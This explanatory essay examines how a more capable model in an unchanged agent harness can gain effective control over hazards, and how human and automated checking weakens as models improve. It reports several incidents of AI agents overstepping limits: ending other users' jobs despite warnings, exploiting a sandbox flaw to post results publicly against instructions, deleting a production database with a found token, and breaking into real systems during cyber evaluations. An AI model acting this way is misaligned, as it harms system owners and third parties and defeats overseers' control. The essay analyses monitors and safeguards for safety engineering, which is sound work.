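# Upgrading the model inside an unchanged AI system: how control over hazards can grow without a recorded change

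## What changes when only the model changes?

An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model chooses actions and ordinary programs carry them out. The model receives a task and a list of tools. It then picks a tool call, reads the result and picks the next call until the task ends. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) observes that agents already buy things, make bookings and send mail for people. Robot models extend the same arrangement to physical machinery.

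The model is one part of such a system, and it is often easy to replace. A model swap replaces the model and keeps everything else the same, and an upgrade is a swap to a more capable model. Operators upgrade because the new model finishes more tasks and makes fewer mistakes. But an agent that can open valves or delete databases has some degree of control over hazards, which safety engineers recorded when they assessed the system with its old model. An upgrade can increase that control even if nobody changes the tools, the permissions or the recorded assessment.

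### The parts of an agent and its documents

A model by itself only produces text. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) gives the formula "Agent = Model + Harness", where the harness is all the code, configuration and execution logic that is not the model. In a narrower sense, the harness is the scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions, calls its tools and feeds back the results. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, use the word for the whole layer between the model and its surroundings. They divide that layer into eight components, including memory, tool interfaces, a permission model and a sandbox, which limits what the agent's code can reach. "Integration" is a convenient word for everything an engineer places a model in: scaffold, tools, permissions and safeguards.

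Tools are the functions an agent can call, such as reading a file or starting a pump. Permissions determine which calls run automatically, which need a person's approval and which the scaffold blocks. An independent safeguard is a person, device or program outside the model that can detect a hazardous action and stop it in time, so a supervisor who reads the log the next morning does not qualify.

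These parts can fail separately. Gertler and colleagues point out that a process properly isolated in a sandbox can still destroy something inside its own workspace, and that permissions such as approval rules cannot contain a process that has already escaped. Permissions and safeguards can also fail separately. An approval rule brings in a person only for the calls it covers, so even a careful, well-trained operator may never see the call that matters.

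*Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) defines a harness as six elements, H = (A, T, R, Π, Φ, Σ). A stands for the acting components, which contain the language models, T for the tools and R for the resources in the environment. Π is the permission policy, Φ governs which information may pass between agents, and Σ is the protocol for delegating tasks, confirming actions and checking results. A model upgrade changes the contents of A and can leave the other five elements identical, character for character.

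Several kinds of document describe such a system. A model card accompanies a model's release, and an agent card covers an agent's role, memory, tool integrations and monitoring. Defence programs also keep safety records. Under the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012), the main one is a Hazard Tracking System, which logs hazards, their risk assessments, the measures chosen against them and the formal decisions to accept the remaining risk. The government also records the system configuration on which each acceptance is based.

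Gertler and colleagues propose a fuller record for agents, with a mandatory field for "model pairing". They count a change of model as a material change that belongs in the log, so their record would show the replacement. But it has no mandatory field for what effects the new pairing can have in the world.

### An invented example: the fuel depot

The depot in this example and its numbers are invented. A military depot stores fuel in several tanks, and an AI agent moves fuel between them through a valve-control interface. The agent can read tank levels, set a volume and start a transfer. An operator must confirm every transfer above 50 cubic metres. Each tank also has a high-level switch, independent of the agent's software, that stops the pump when the fuel reaches a set height.

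In MIL-STD-882E, a hazard is a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, which is an unplanned event causing death, injury, or damage to property or the environment. At the depot, the hazard is an overfill and the mishap is the fire that can follow. This also happened at the Buncefield depot in Hertfordshire, England, where petrol was flowing into Tank 912 on the night of 10 December 2005. According to the Competent Authority Strategic Management Group's *Buncefield*, the gauge stuck and the independent high-level switch did not work, so the control room had no warning before the explosion.

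Suppose the agent receives an order to move 400 cubic metres from one tank to another. The old model can manage only a single large transfer, so it sets the volume to 400 and waits for the operator to confirm. It fails at longer plans because it loses count of what it has already moved, and the engineers who tested it knew this.

The new model splits the same order into ten transfers of 40 cubic metres. None of them needs a person's confirmation, so the job finishes sooner. The new model breaks no rule, and all ten transfers appear in the log.

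Suppose also that a delivery from outside is on its way to the receiving tank and the agent's level reading does not yet reflect it. An operator who had to confirm a transfer of 400 cubic metres might have remembered the delivery, but with ten small transfers, no request reaches the operator. The high-level switch is now the only thing that would stop the pump, though it may well do so in time.

The depot's system record looks like this:

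| Entry | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Model A | Model B |
| Scaffold | Depot agent software, version 3.1 | Depot agent software, version 3.1 |
| Tools | Read level, set volume, start transfer | Read level, set volume, start transfer |
| Permission rule | Operator confirms transfers above 50 m³ | Operator confirms transfers above 50 m³ |
| Independent safeguards | Operator; high-level switch | Operator; high-level switch |
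| Hazard | Overfill leading to fire | Overfill leading to fire |
| Software's control over the hazard | No bulk movement without the operator | No bulk movement without the operator |

Only the first row differs. If that row holds an alias (a name whose underlying model the provider can replace), it stays the same too. The last row is no longer true after the upgrade.

### Designed and effective authority

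That last row is the depot's designed authority, which is the control over hazards that engineers have attributed to the software in the system's documents. Effective authority is the control the software can actually exercise before anyone or anything stops it. The two were the same with the old model, but with the new one the agent can move a tankful of fuel without the operator stopping it, which the documents still describe as impossible.

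The distinction comes from computer security. In *Paradigm Regained* (2003), Miller and Shapiro separate permission, which covers the actions a program may perform on objects it can reach directly, from authority, which covers the effects it can cause directly or through other programs. In their example, Alice has permission to read a password file and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file but not permission. His authority depends on both how the permissions are arranged and how Alice behaves.

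Authority can therefore change while every permission stays the same. In *Permity* (2026), a thread that Nicol opened on a security mailing list, the computer scientist Alan Karp concluded that if a service starts to behave differently, the authority of anyone permitted to call it changes too. Another participant, Chip Morningstar, noted that aerospace engineers use "control authority" similarly, for the capacity of thrusters and control surfaces to make a vehicle respond.

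The old distinction is even harder to apply to agents, because an agent decides which requests to make. In conventional software, trusted code fixes the possible requests in advance, and a reviewer can read a list of permissions with that code in mind. Wei and Xiong argue that an agent's permissions don't determine their effects. For example, permission to send mail doesn't determine which mail the agent sends. "Permissions name interfaces; authority describes consequences," they write. At the depot, permission to start a transfer of up to 50 cubic metres names an interface, but how much fuel ends up in which tank depends on the model's plan.

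One could reasonably object that the depot's agent had this authority all along. The rules allowed ten small transfers under the old model too, but that model could not make use of them. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes competence (what an agent can infer or plan), affordance (the actions its harness makes expressible) and authority (the effects the surrounding system will permit). In these terms, which fit the objection, the upgrade raised the agent's competence and left its authority unchanged. But the paper also lists a switch of model among the changes that can make an old grant of authority stale, because what selects the actions has changed, and it recommends measuring the agent again.

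This is largely a disagreement about a word, but it has a practical side, which two kinds of bound in Miller and Shapiro's paper illustrate. An arrangement-only bound considers only permissions and implicitly treats every program as hostile. An engineer who worked that way would have written at the outset that the agent can fill a tank in steps of 40 cubic metres, and no upgrade could have made that statement false. A partially behavioural bound also relies on how particular programs behave. It is tighter and justifies useful designs that an arrangement-only bound would rule out, but it holds only as long as those programs keep behaving that way. "No bulk movement without the operator" was a behavioural bound because it relied on the old model's inability to count, although nobody at the depot labelled it as one.

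(The term has at least one other use. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, means by "effective authority" the authority that current evidence and policy justify giving an agent, which is nearly the reverse of what an agent can do regardless of its paperwork.)

This kind of upgrade is silent in that the documents and approvals do not record the change in control, though the upgrade itself may be widely known and the depot's staff may have asked for it. *SchemaCaps* (2026) describes a similar problem with tools. A supplier publishes a new version of a tool that accepts more powerful arguments, such as a choice of command interpreter, and the user's earlier approval stays in force. A program can catch that change by comparing the old and new schemas, which are formal descriptions of the tool's arguments. After a model swap the schemas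 are identical, so the comparison finds nothing.

### Why authority and risk can move in opposite directions

None of this means that the upgraded depot is more dangerous. Risk, in MIL-STD-882E, combines the severity of a mishap with its probability, and the probability depends on what the model tends to do as well as on what it can do. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on one of the company's Claude models, has a useful way of dividing it: for a model to cause harm, it must attempt the harmful action and the attempt must succeed. With severity added, that gives

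risk = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt) × severity.

Anthropic's report excludes honest mistakes, but the same calculation applies to them if "attempt" means starting a hazardous sequence for any reason. A better-behaved model lowers the first factor, but greater effective authority raises the second and sometimes the severity as well.

Some invented figures for the depot show how the factors can change the risk in opposite directions. Say the old model starts a hazardous transfer once in 1,000 tasks. Out of every 100 such transfers, the operator catches 98 and a poorly maintained switch catches one of the remaining two, so an overfill happens once in 100,000 tasks. The new model reads tank levels far more reliably and starts a hazardous transfer once in 100,000 tasks, but the operator no longer sees it and the switch still catches half. Overfills now happen once in 200,000 tasks.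 The risk has halved, but the share of hazardous transfers that end in an overfill has risen from 1 percent to 50 percent.

The result is sensitive to the first factor. If the new model started a hazardous sequence once in 10,000 tasks, still only a tenth as often as its predecessor, overfills would be five times as frequent as before the upgrade.

Anthropic described a real case of the less favourable sort in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to a limited set of customers in April 2026. The model was its best aligned to date on essentially every measure the company had, meaning its behaviour came closest to what its developers intended. Anthropic still thought the model likely posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. It compared the model to a seasoned mountaineering guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because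 people hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs.

The incidents behind this judgement were rare, and the severe ones all involved earlier versions of the model. Those versions were already less prone to unwanted actions than the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. In one incident, a researcher asked the model to end a single evaluation job, and it also ended every user's similar jobs, despite specific warnings to be careful.

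This is good evidence that propensity and risk can diverge, but it is not a clean test of an upgrade. The ratings are the developer's own judgements. Anthropic's staff had also given the model wider access than earlier models and checked on it less often, so the integration changed along with the model. The *Alignment Risk Update* still rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, an upgrade to Sonnet 4.6, likewise rates alignment risk as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models.

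MIL-STD-882E also rates control separately from risk, using a software control category for a software function's degree of autonomy and control, and a risk level for severity and probability. An engineer at the depot who tracked only the overfill rate might see it fall after the upgrade, and would have no reason to suspect that the operator was no longer involved.

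## How can a more capable model gain control with the same permissions?

An upgrade can raise an agent's effective authority in four ways. The new model may use permitted actions, or combinations of them, that the old model never managed. It may complete longer sequences of actions, or act too fast for anyone to intervene. Safeguards that engineers tuned to the old model's mistakes may also detect fewer of the new model's hazardous actions. Several of these can happen together, as they did at the depot.

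### Permitted actions the old model never managed

Operators often grant permissions by tool, and one tool can do many things. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) gives the example of a standing permission for a file tool, which covers both harmless listing and destructive deletion because both share the same tool identifier. If the old model only ever listed files, its operators had little reason to think about deletion.

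Permissions can also overlap. *AuthorityLens* (2026) lists the permissions of the coding agent OpenCode, whose "Plan" preset denies the agent its ordinary file-editing tool but lets it run shell commands, which can also change files. With the same permissions, a model that gives up when the scaffold refuses the editing tool has close to read-only access, while a model fluent in the shell can still change files. As Zhang and Zhang put it, a broad grant "silently transfers excess authority to later versions of the principal", where the principal is the agent that holds the grant.

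How much of this unused room an agent can reach depends on both the model and the scaffold. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, discuss the reverse case, where the scaffold changes around a frozen model. They assume that the model limits what any scaffold can achieve. If so, upgrading the model raises that limit.

A more capable model can gain control through persistence as well as skill. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long-running tasks and tried internally. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached a limit of their environment, but this one often kept trying. In one evaluation, it had instructions to post its results only to Slack. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then published the results on GitHub, which the public benchmark's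 instructions called for. Earlier models had given up on that step.

By OpenAI's account, the change of model made the difference in this case, although the access came from a flaw rather than a permission. OpenAI based that account on what it saw in use, not on a controlled comparison.

### Longer sequences

Many hazards take more than one action to bring about. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes n steps in a row with probability pⁿ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the longest task H that a model can complete with a success rate s:

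H ≈ ln(s) / ln(p).

A model that is 90 percent reliable per step has a one in two chance of completing a sequence of about 7 steps. At 99 percent reliability, it has the same chance of completing about 69 steps, and at 99.9 percent, about 693. A modest-looking gain on a single-step test can therefore make the feasible sequence ten times as long.

Sinha and colleagues also tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. On every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best model that answered without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 percent accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones that had started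 out equally accurate, so comparing them on one step would not have revealed the difference.

Models that reason before they answer did far better. In a version where the leading models of 2025 had to do all the steps in a single turn, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps and Claude Sonnet 4, the next best, completed 432.

### Less time to intervene

Suppose an operator looks at a screen every ten minutes and needs two minutes to shut a valve. The operator can always stop a hazardous sequence that takes twelve minutes or longer. Now suppose a new model finishes the same sequence in five minutes, while the screen, the operator and the valve stay the same. The operator then has to look within the first three minutes to stop it, which will happen only 30 percent of the time.

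Noticing a problem can take much longer than stopping it. On 25 July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute started a cybersecurity evaluation in which agents took actions outside the simulated network. According to OpenAI (2026), which had a model in the evaluation, the institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, up to three days after the activity began, and staff contained it within roughly an hour.

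A more capable model isn't always faster, since models that reason at length can take longer over each step. Some processes also limit how much time a faster model can save. The depot's pump takes the same time to move 400 cubic metres whichever model starts it, so a faster model saves time only between transfers, whereas deleting a database has no comparable minimum time.

### Safeguards tuned to the old model's mistakes

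Engineers usually develop an automatic check by trying it on the errors they have seen. A better model makes fewer errors, but the ones that remain may look different.

*Variation in Verification* (2025) measured something close to this by pairing 15 models that solved problems with 15 that checked the solutions. The checkers mostly recognised correct answers well. But across three subject areas, nearly every checker rejected a substantially smaller share of wrong answers as the solving models became stronger. This is partly because weaker models more often contradict themselves and make other surface errors, which are easy to spot.

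This doesn't necessarily mean that more errors get through, because a stronger model also makes fewer of them, just as the depot's new model began fewer hazardous transfers. The study also looked at wrong answers on test problems rather than hazardous actions in a plant, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't measure how large the effect would be in a plant.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) surveys 58 studies of the automatic verifiers that developers use to grade models during reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for answers the verifier accepts. The verifiers' errors shift as the model improves, so their accuracy before training is a poor guide to their accuracy during it. This shift is probably larger than any that a model swap would cause, because training pushes the model towards whatever the verifier accepts. But the survey's advice to measure a verifier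 on the model's own outputs applies readily to swaps too.

Safeguards can also look at the wrong unit. OpenAI found that many of its controls examined one action at a time, and that its long-running model could take steps that each looked acceptable but together led to an outcome nobody would have approved. Its existing evaluations had not caught the problem. OpenAI paused access, built a monitor that follows the whole course of a session, and replayed some of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. So a safeguard that an upgrade has weakened can recover, but in this case it took failures in actual use to show what needed changing. (Human reviewers can weaken as safeguards too, if they check a better model's work less carefully.)

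### A simple model of effective authority

A short formula puts the four mechanisms together. For one hazard, let r be the chance that the agent completes the hazardous sequence once it has begun, if nothing intervenes. Let d be the chance that an independent safeguard stops it in time. Effective authority over that hazard is then

A = r(1 − d).

A more capable model can raise r from zero by finding new uses for permitted actions, and it raises r further by carrying out long sequences more reliably. d falls when the model acts faster or the safeguards suit it less well. A single change can raise r and lower d, as when the depot's smaller transfers made the job feasible and bypassed the operator.

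Here is an invented example with 20 steps:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability per step | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| r, the chance of completing 20 steps | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| d, the chance that a safeguard stops it in time | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| A = r(1 − d) | 0.006 | 0.16 |

Effective authority has grown about 27-fold. Better reliability accounts for a factor of 6.7 and weaker safeguards for a factor of 4. If only reliability had changed, A would have been 0.04. The fall in d from 0.95 to 0.80 raises the share of sequences that safeguards miss from one in twenty to one in five.

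A is the middle factor in the earlier risk calculation, so the risk also depends on how often the agent begins such a sequence. With these numbers and the same severity, the risk falls only if the new model begins hazardous sequences less than a twenty-seventh as often as the old one. That may well happen if the sequences start from misreadings that the new model rarely makes.

Because r has to describe what the agent can do, an engineer should estimate it for a model that keeps going. A model's tendency to stop on its own is part of its behaviour, so it should be counted in how often the model attempts harm. It doesn't count towards d, because an independent safeguard has to be outside the model.

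### What happens without the assumptions

The calculation of r assumes that all steps are independent and equally reliable, and that every error is final. But real agents often notice an error and try again. Suppose a failed step does no damage and the model gets one more attempt at it, with the same chance of success. Reliability per step then rises from 0.90 to 0.99, or from 0.99 to 0.9999. The next table shows the effect on the example, with d falling from 0.95 to 0.80 as before.

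| Assumption | Old r | New r | Old A | New A | Growth in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery from errors | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.006 | 0.16 | 27 times |
| Both models retry once | 0.82 | 0.998 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 5 times |
| Only the new model retries | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.006 | 0.20 | 33 times |
| No recovery; new model averages 0.95 per step on long tasks | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.006 | 0.07 | 12 times |

The upgrade adds more authority if only the new model can recover, because an old model that could also recover already had much of that authority.

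The last row allows for steps that become harder inside a longer task. Sinha and colleagues found that models without written reasoning made more mistakes when their earlier mistakes were still in view, though reasoning models largely escaped this. But in four preregistered experiments on two open reasoning models, Zhao (2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*) found that doubling the number of steps in a task lowered accuracy on the same first steps each time. The longer lists of data in the prompt seemed to contribute most to the drop. An engineer who measures reliability on short tests may therefore overestimate r for a long sequence.

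Differences between tasks have the opposite effect. A model might be 99 percent reliable per step on half of the hazardous sequences and 81 percent reliable on the other half. Its average of 90 percent would imply an r of 0.12 for 20 steps. But it would complete 82 percent of the easier sequences and about 1 percent of the harder ones, so the true average r is 0.42.

The same difficulty arises with agents' success on tasks of different lengths. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) suggested that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute the task would take a person, which would give each agent a half-life. He later concluded that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao shows that the published curves cannot show which is right, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same curve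 as a declining rate. Repeating each task several times helps show whether the failures cluster in particular tasks. For a known hazard, running the whole sequence repeatedly in a simulator is safer than calculating r from an average step.

The safeguard term, d, also relies on assumptions. Strictly, it should be the chance of stopping sequences the agent would otherwise have completed, and this can depend on how the agent carries them out. If a monitor has a 5 percent chance of catching each step, it stops 64 percent of 20-step sequences. If a new model reached the same result in five steps, a monitor with the same 5 percent chance per step would stop it only 23 percent of the time.

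### Access that operators did not know about

In two incidents from 2026, agents used access that nobody responsible for them had noticed. The first happened to PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental firms. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates it to 24 April. A coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing routine work in a staging (testing) environment when it hit a credential mismatch. The agent searched unrelated files, found an access token for the hosting company Railway and deleted the production database with a single command.

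PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains. In a passage quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, the founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the company had "no idea" the token could also delete production volumes. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writing that the token had the widest available scope and that the process for creating it did not make the narrower ones obvious. Railway recovered the data.

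None of these accounts mentions a change of model. The case shows that an agent found unused access, but an earlier model might have found it too.

The second incident involved several models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which models had to break into fictional targets. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor its testing partner, Irregular, knew. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, belonging to three organisations in all.

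Four of those runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. The model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, after wrongly concluding that the internet it saw was a simulation. A newer research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it identified the company as real. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

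The three models faced different scenarios, and Anthropic warns that this was not a controlled comparison. The attacks mostly used basic techniques. OpenAI reports that its own models also found an open connection in one of Irregular's tests and that one of them exploited a real website, again without a sophisticated escape. These incidents are good evidence that operators can be wrong about what an agent can reach, but much weaker evidence that a model change exposed the error. The sandbox case at OpenAI is more informative on that question.

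### When an upgrade adds no authority

An upgrade adds no authority over a hazard if something outside the model already rules out the outcome. Zhang and Zhang give a formal version of this for permissions. The user fixes a ceiling B, the set of effects that the agent may ever cause, and a monitor checks each action before it runs. Their proof is a chain of inclusions:

actual effects ⊆ effects the monitor checked ⊆ authority now active ⊆ B.

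If the chain holds for every action, changing the model cannot take the agent past the ceiling B. The chain holds only if every relevant action passes through the monitor, the monitor never underestimates an action's effects, and the agent cannot alter the monitor. A new model can still gain authority below B that the old one lacked.

The ceiling also has to limit the right quantity. The depot's rule limits each unconfirmed transfer to 50 cubic metres but does not limit their total. A limit of 50 cubic metres per shift without confirmation would have stopped the new model's plan after the first transfer. Zhang and Zhang's full model includes a budget for the number of protected actions, and a budget of one unconfirmed transfer per shift would have had the same effect.

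Physical limits can be even firmer. If the supplying tank holds less fuel than the receiving tank has room for, and nothing else feeds the receiving tank, no sequence of valve commands can cause an overfill. A high-level switch gives similar protection only while it works, and the one at Buncefield did not work.

Delays can also help against any model. After the PocketOS incident, Railway changed its programming interface so that a deleted volume can be recovered for 48 hours (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). Its dashboard already worked that way. The agent can still issue the command just as quickly, but someone now has two days to notice and reverse it.

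An upgrade adds little if the old model could already complete the sequence. For a hazard that takes three steps, raising reliability from 0.99 to 0.999 per step raises r only from 0.970 to 0.997. The gain is also small for a single destructive command that any recent model can issue. Effective authority over such hazards was already high before the upgrade, and it can rise much further only if d falls, for instance if the new model finishes all three steps before the operator looks at the screen.

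## Do people check less when the model is better?

People provide many of the safeguards behind d, and how closely they check may depend on how good they think the model is. An operator who has watched a model get things right for months has less reason to read its next request carefully. Economists described this kind of drop in checking within companies long before AI agents existed.

### Formal and real authority

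*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, for example, but top executives may dominate the board and rubber-stamp whatever the divisions propose. Real authority tends to go to whoever is better informed. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but she will let his decision stand if he knows much more than she does and they want roughly the same things.

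In their model, a principal (the boss) hires an agent (a subordinate) to find a project worth carrying out. At first neither knows what any project would yield. The principal's effort E is the probability that she finds out, and the agent's effort e is the probability that he does. The principal's favourite project is worth B to her, and the agent's favourite is worth b to him. The agent's favourite project gives the principal αB on average, where α, between 0 and 1, is the congruence of their interests.

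A principal who has found out the payoffs picks her own favourite. If only the agent knows them, he proposes his favourite and she approves it, because αB is better than nothing and a blind choice could turn out much worse. The agent therefore gets his way with probability

(1 − E)e.

This is his real authority, although the principal keeps the full right to decide. It has the same form as r(1 − d), the earlier formula for effective authority, except that the principal chooses E.

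To see how she chooses it, suppose effort E costs her cE²/2. If she knows the payoffs she gets B for certain, and otherwise she gets αB with probability e, so knowing is worth (1 − αe)B to her. She adds effort until the next bit of it costs as much as it brings in, which happens when cE = (1 − αe)B. Her best response is therefore

E = (B/c)(1 − αe).

The agent's effort matters only when the principal is uninformed, so it is worth (1 − E)b to him. If it costs him ke²/2, his best response is

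e = m(1 − E), where m = b/k.

A better agent makes checking less worthwhile, and less checking encourages the agent to try harder. Aghion and Tirole use more general cost functions than the quadratic ones here, which keep the arithmetic easy. They also find that a principal checks less when she has too many subordinates or too little time. Both could happen to an operator whose employer gives her more agents to supervise because each one now needs less help.

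### A worked example

Let B/c and α both be 0.8, so that E = 0.8(1 − 0.8e). A better agent finds good projects at a lower cost, which raises m from 0.5 to 1. Solving the two equations together gives the first and last columns of this table. The middle column shows what would happen if the principal kept checking as much as before.

| | Old agent | Better agent, same checking | Better agent, principal adjusts |
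|---|---|---|---|
| Principal's effort, E | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| Agent's effort, e | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Agent's real authority, (1 − E)e | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Principal's payoff before the cost of checking | 0.74B | 0.78B | 0.69B |
| Principal's payoff after the cost of checking | 0.43B | 0.46B | 0.57B |

The agent's real authority rises about sevenfold, but it would only have doubled if the principal had kept checking as much as before. Most of the rise comes from her checking less, both directly and because the agent makes more effort when she interferes less.

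The principal still does better on average, rising from 0.43B to 0.57B. But the whole gain comes from the effort she saves on supervision, and the projects bring in slightly less than before. Someone who is affected by the results but does none of the supervision, such as a neighbour of the fuel depot, would be slightly worse off.

Her gain also depends on α. If α were 0.2, she would go on checking almost as much as before, the agent's real authority would rise only from 0.02 to 0.06, and she would gain less than 0.01B. If she believes α is 0.8 and reduces her checking to match, but it is really below about 0.28, the better agent leaves her worse off than the old one did.

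### Where a model and its overseer fit the theory badly

A language model doesn't choose its effort the way an employee does, and there is little reason to think it works harder because nobody is checking. In the example, if an upgrade doubles e from 0.15 to 0.29 and only the principal responds, she lowers E to 0.61 and real authority reaches 0.11 rather than 0.31. Her reduced checking then accounts for less than half of the rise in real authority.

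Aghion and Tirole's model may also not fit this kind of decision. They contrast it with monitoring models, in which both sides know in advance which actions are wrong, such as embezzlement. In those models, more checking makes the agent behave better instead of discouraging him. Both sides know in advance that an overfill is wrong, so the monitoring models apply at least partly to the depot's operator.

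The principal in the theory also knows how good her agent is, whereas an operator has to learn this from experience. If the provider changes the model behind an alias, the operator may not know that it has changed.

The principal approves proposals without checking them only because each is good for her on average. Aghion and Tirole note that if one of the projects would bring her a loss, she can withhold approval until the agent shows, with information she can verify, that he is proposing a different one. An operator at the depot could likewise refuse to confirm any transfer without a verified level reading, however good the model has become.

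### When the person is the one who works less

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapted the theory to AI and changed the roles. The person is now the agent who makes an effort, and the AI works for the principal. The AI learns the payoffs with a fixed probability (q in the formulas), without effort.

 

With quadratic costs and b = 1, the person's effort is 1 − q if the AI has the final decision and 1 − βq if the person has it, where β measures how well the AI's choice suits that person. Effort falls in both cases as the AI improves. It falls more slowly when the person has the final decision, but even then it stays constant only if the AI's choices are worth nothing to them (β = 0).

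An organisation may then do better with a worse AI, or with none. When α = 0.8, as before, a person working without an AI makes full effort and the principal gets 0.80B. Giving the decision to an AI with q = 0.5 halves that effort, and the principal gets only 0.70B. The AI is better than no AI only if q is above 0.75, and a perfect AI makes the person's effort irrelevant. The problem therefore arises with an AI of middling quality, which is good enough for people to relax but not good enough to work without them. Athey and colleagues also show that a better AI always benefits the organisation if people's effort responds weakly enough to the AI's quality, so experiments are needed to measure how strongly it responds.

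Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon find that the amount employers must pay reviewers for consistent oversight rises sharply as an AI becomes more reliable, because reviewers spend nearly all their effort on output that is correct (described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When better AI makes oversight harder*). In the model of *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a better AI can tip workers into delegating without enough verification, so the quality of their work may not improve.

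### The recruiter experiment

In an early test, reported in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to read 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview for a software job that required mathematical ability. The applicants' details came from an OECD survey that had measured their mathematical skills, so he could mark each decision right or wrong.

Each recruiter was randomly assigned a near-perfect AI, one with 85 percent accuracy, one with 75 percent accuracy, or no AI. The instructions included the AI's accuracy. Recruiters also practiced with the AI on eight applications, with feedback, before reviewing the 32 that counted.

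Recruiters with the 85 percent AI followed its advice about 21 percentage points more often than those with the 75 percent AI. They spent about 19 seconds on each application, compared with 30 seconds for the group with the worse AI. Recruiters without any AI took about 20 seconds, so the worse AI slowed people down by making them more careful. For an upgrade, though, the relevant comparison is between the two AIs, and recruiters with the better one spent over a third less time on each application.

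The effect on accuracy is much less certain. Recruiters made the right decision 75.4 percent of the time with the worse AI and 74.4 percent with the better one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with the worse AI did better on a ten-point score that also counted their confidence, but that difference was borderline statistically significant.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the better AI would have scored 85 percent alone, so the recruiters' interventions made its results worse. He also notes that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in their wording ("very well" and "well") as well as their percentages. He doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the result for time and effort, which seems fair. Nobody in the experiment went through an upgrade, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly people relax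 when a familiar tool improves.

### Later experiments on checking

People can get worse at checking even if nobody decides to check less. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that people missed a larger share of the items they were looking for when those items were rarer. In one version, where 10 percent of the items were targets, individuals missed more than half of the targets. Pooling more people's judgements usually reduced the misses, but it didn't help in that version because most people were wrong. If the same holds for people who review an agent's actions, they will miss a larger share of the model's errors when it makes fewer of them.

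AI reviewers can also check less when the model they review is better. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), one Claude model checked another's drafts and could look up each of nine lines. When told the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but 96 percent of its reviews used either no lookups or all nine. The switch from none to nine came between error rates of 2 and 5 percent. A modest improvement in the drafting model could therefore lead such a reviewer to stop checking altogether, and more errors might get through than before. The experiment doesn't show that people behave this way.

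A new model may also be more persuasive. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 752 people who had relevant information that the AI lacked. Showing them the AI's reasoning, whether brief or long, made them agree with the AI more and use their own information less. If the depot's operator knows about the delivery and the model doesn't, an upgrade that adds a plausible explanation to each request could likewise make her less likely to act on what she knows.

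### What users of Claude Code did

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines actual use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which at the time asked users to approve each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent.

The agent also worked for longer without stopping in its longest turns. The 99.9th-percentile turn grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, while the median turn stayed at around 45 seconds.

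The longest turns rose smoothly across model releases, whereas they should have jumped with each release if people relaxed as soon as they had a better model. Anthropic suggests that users gradually came to trust the tool and gave it more ambitious work, while the product also improved. Automatic approval rises with experience, which fits this explanation, although people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

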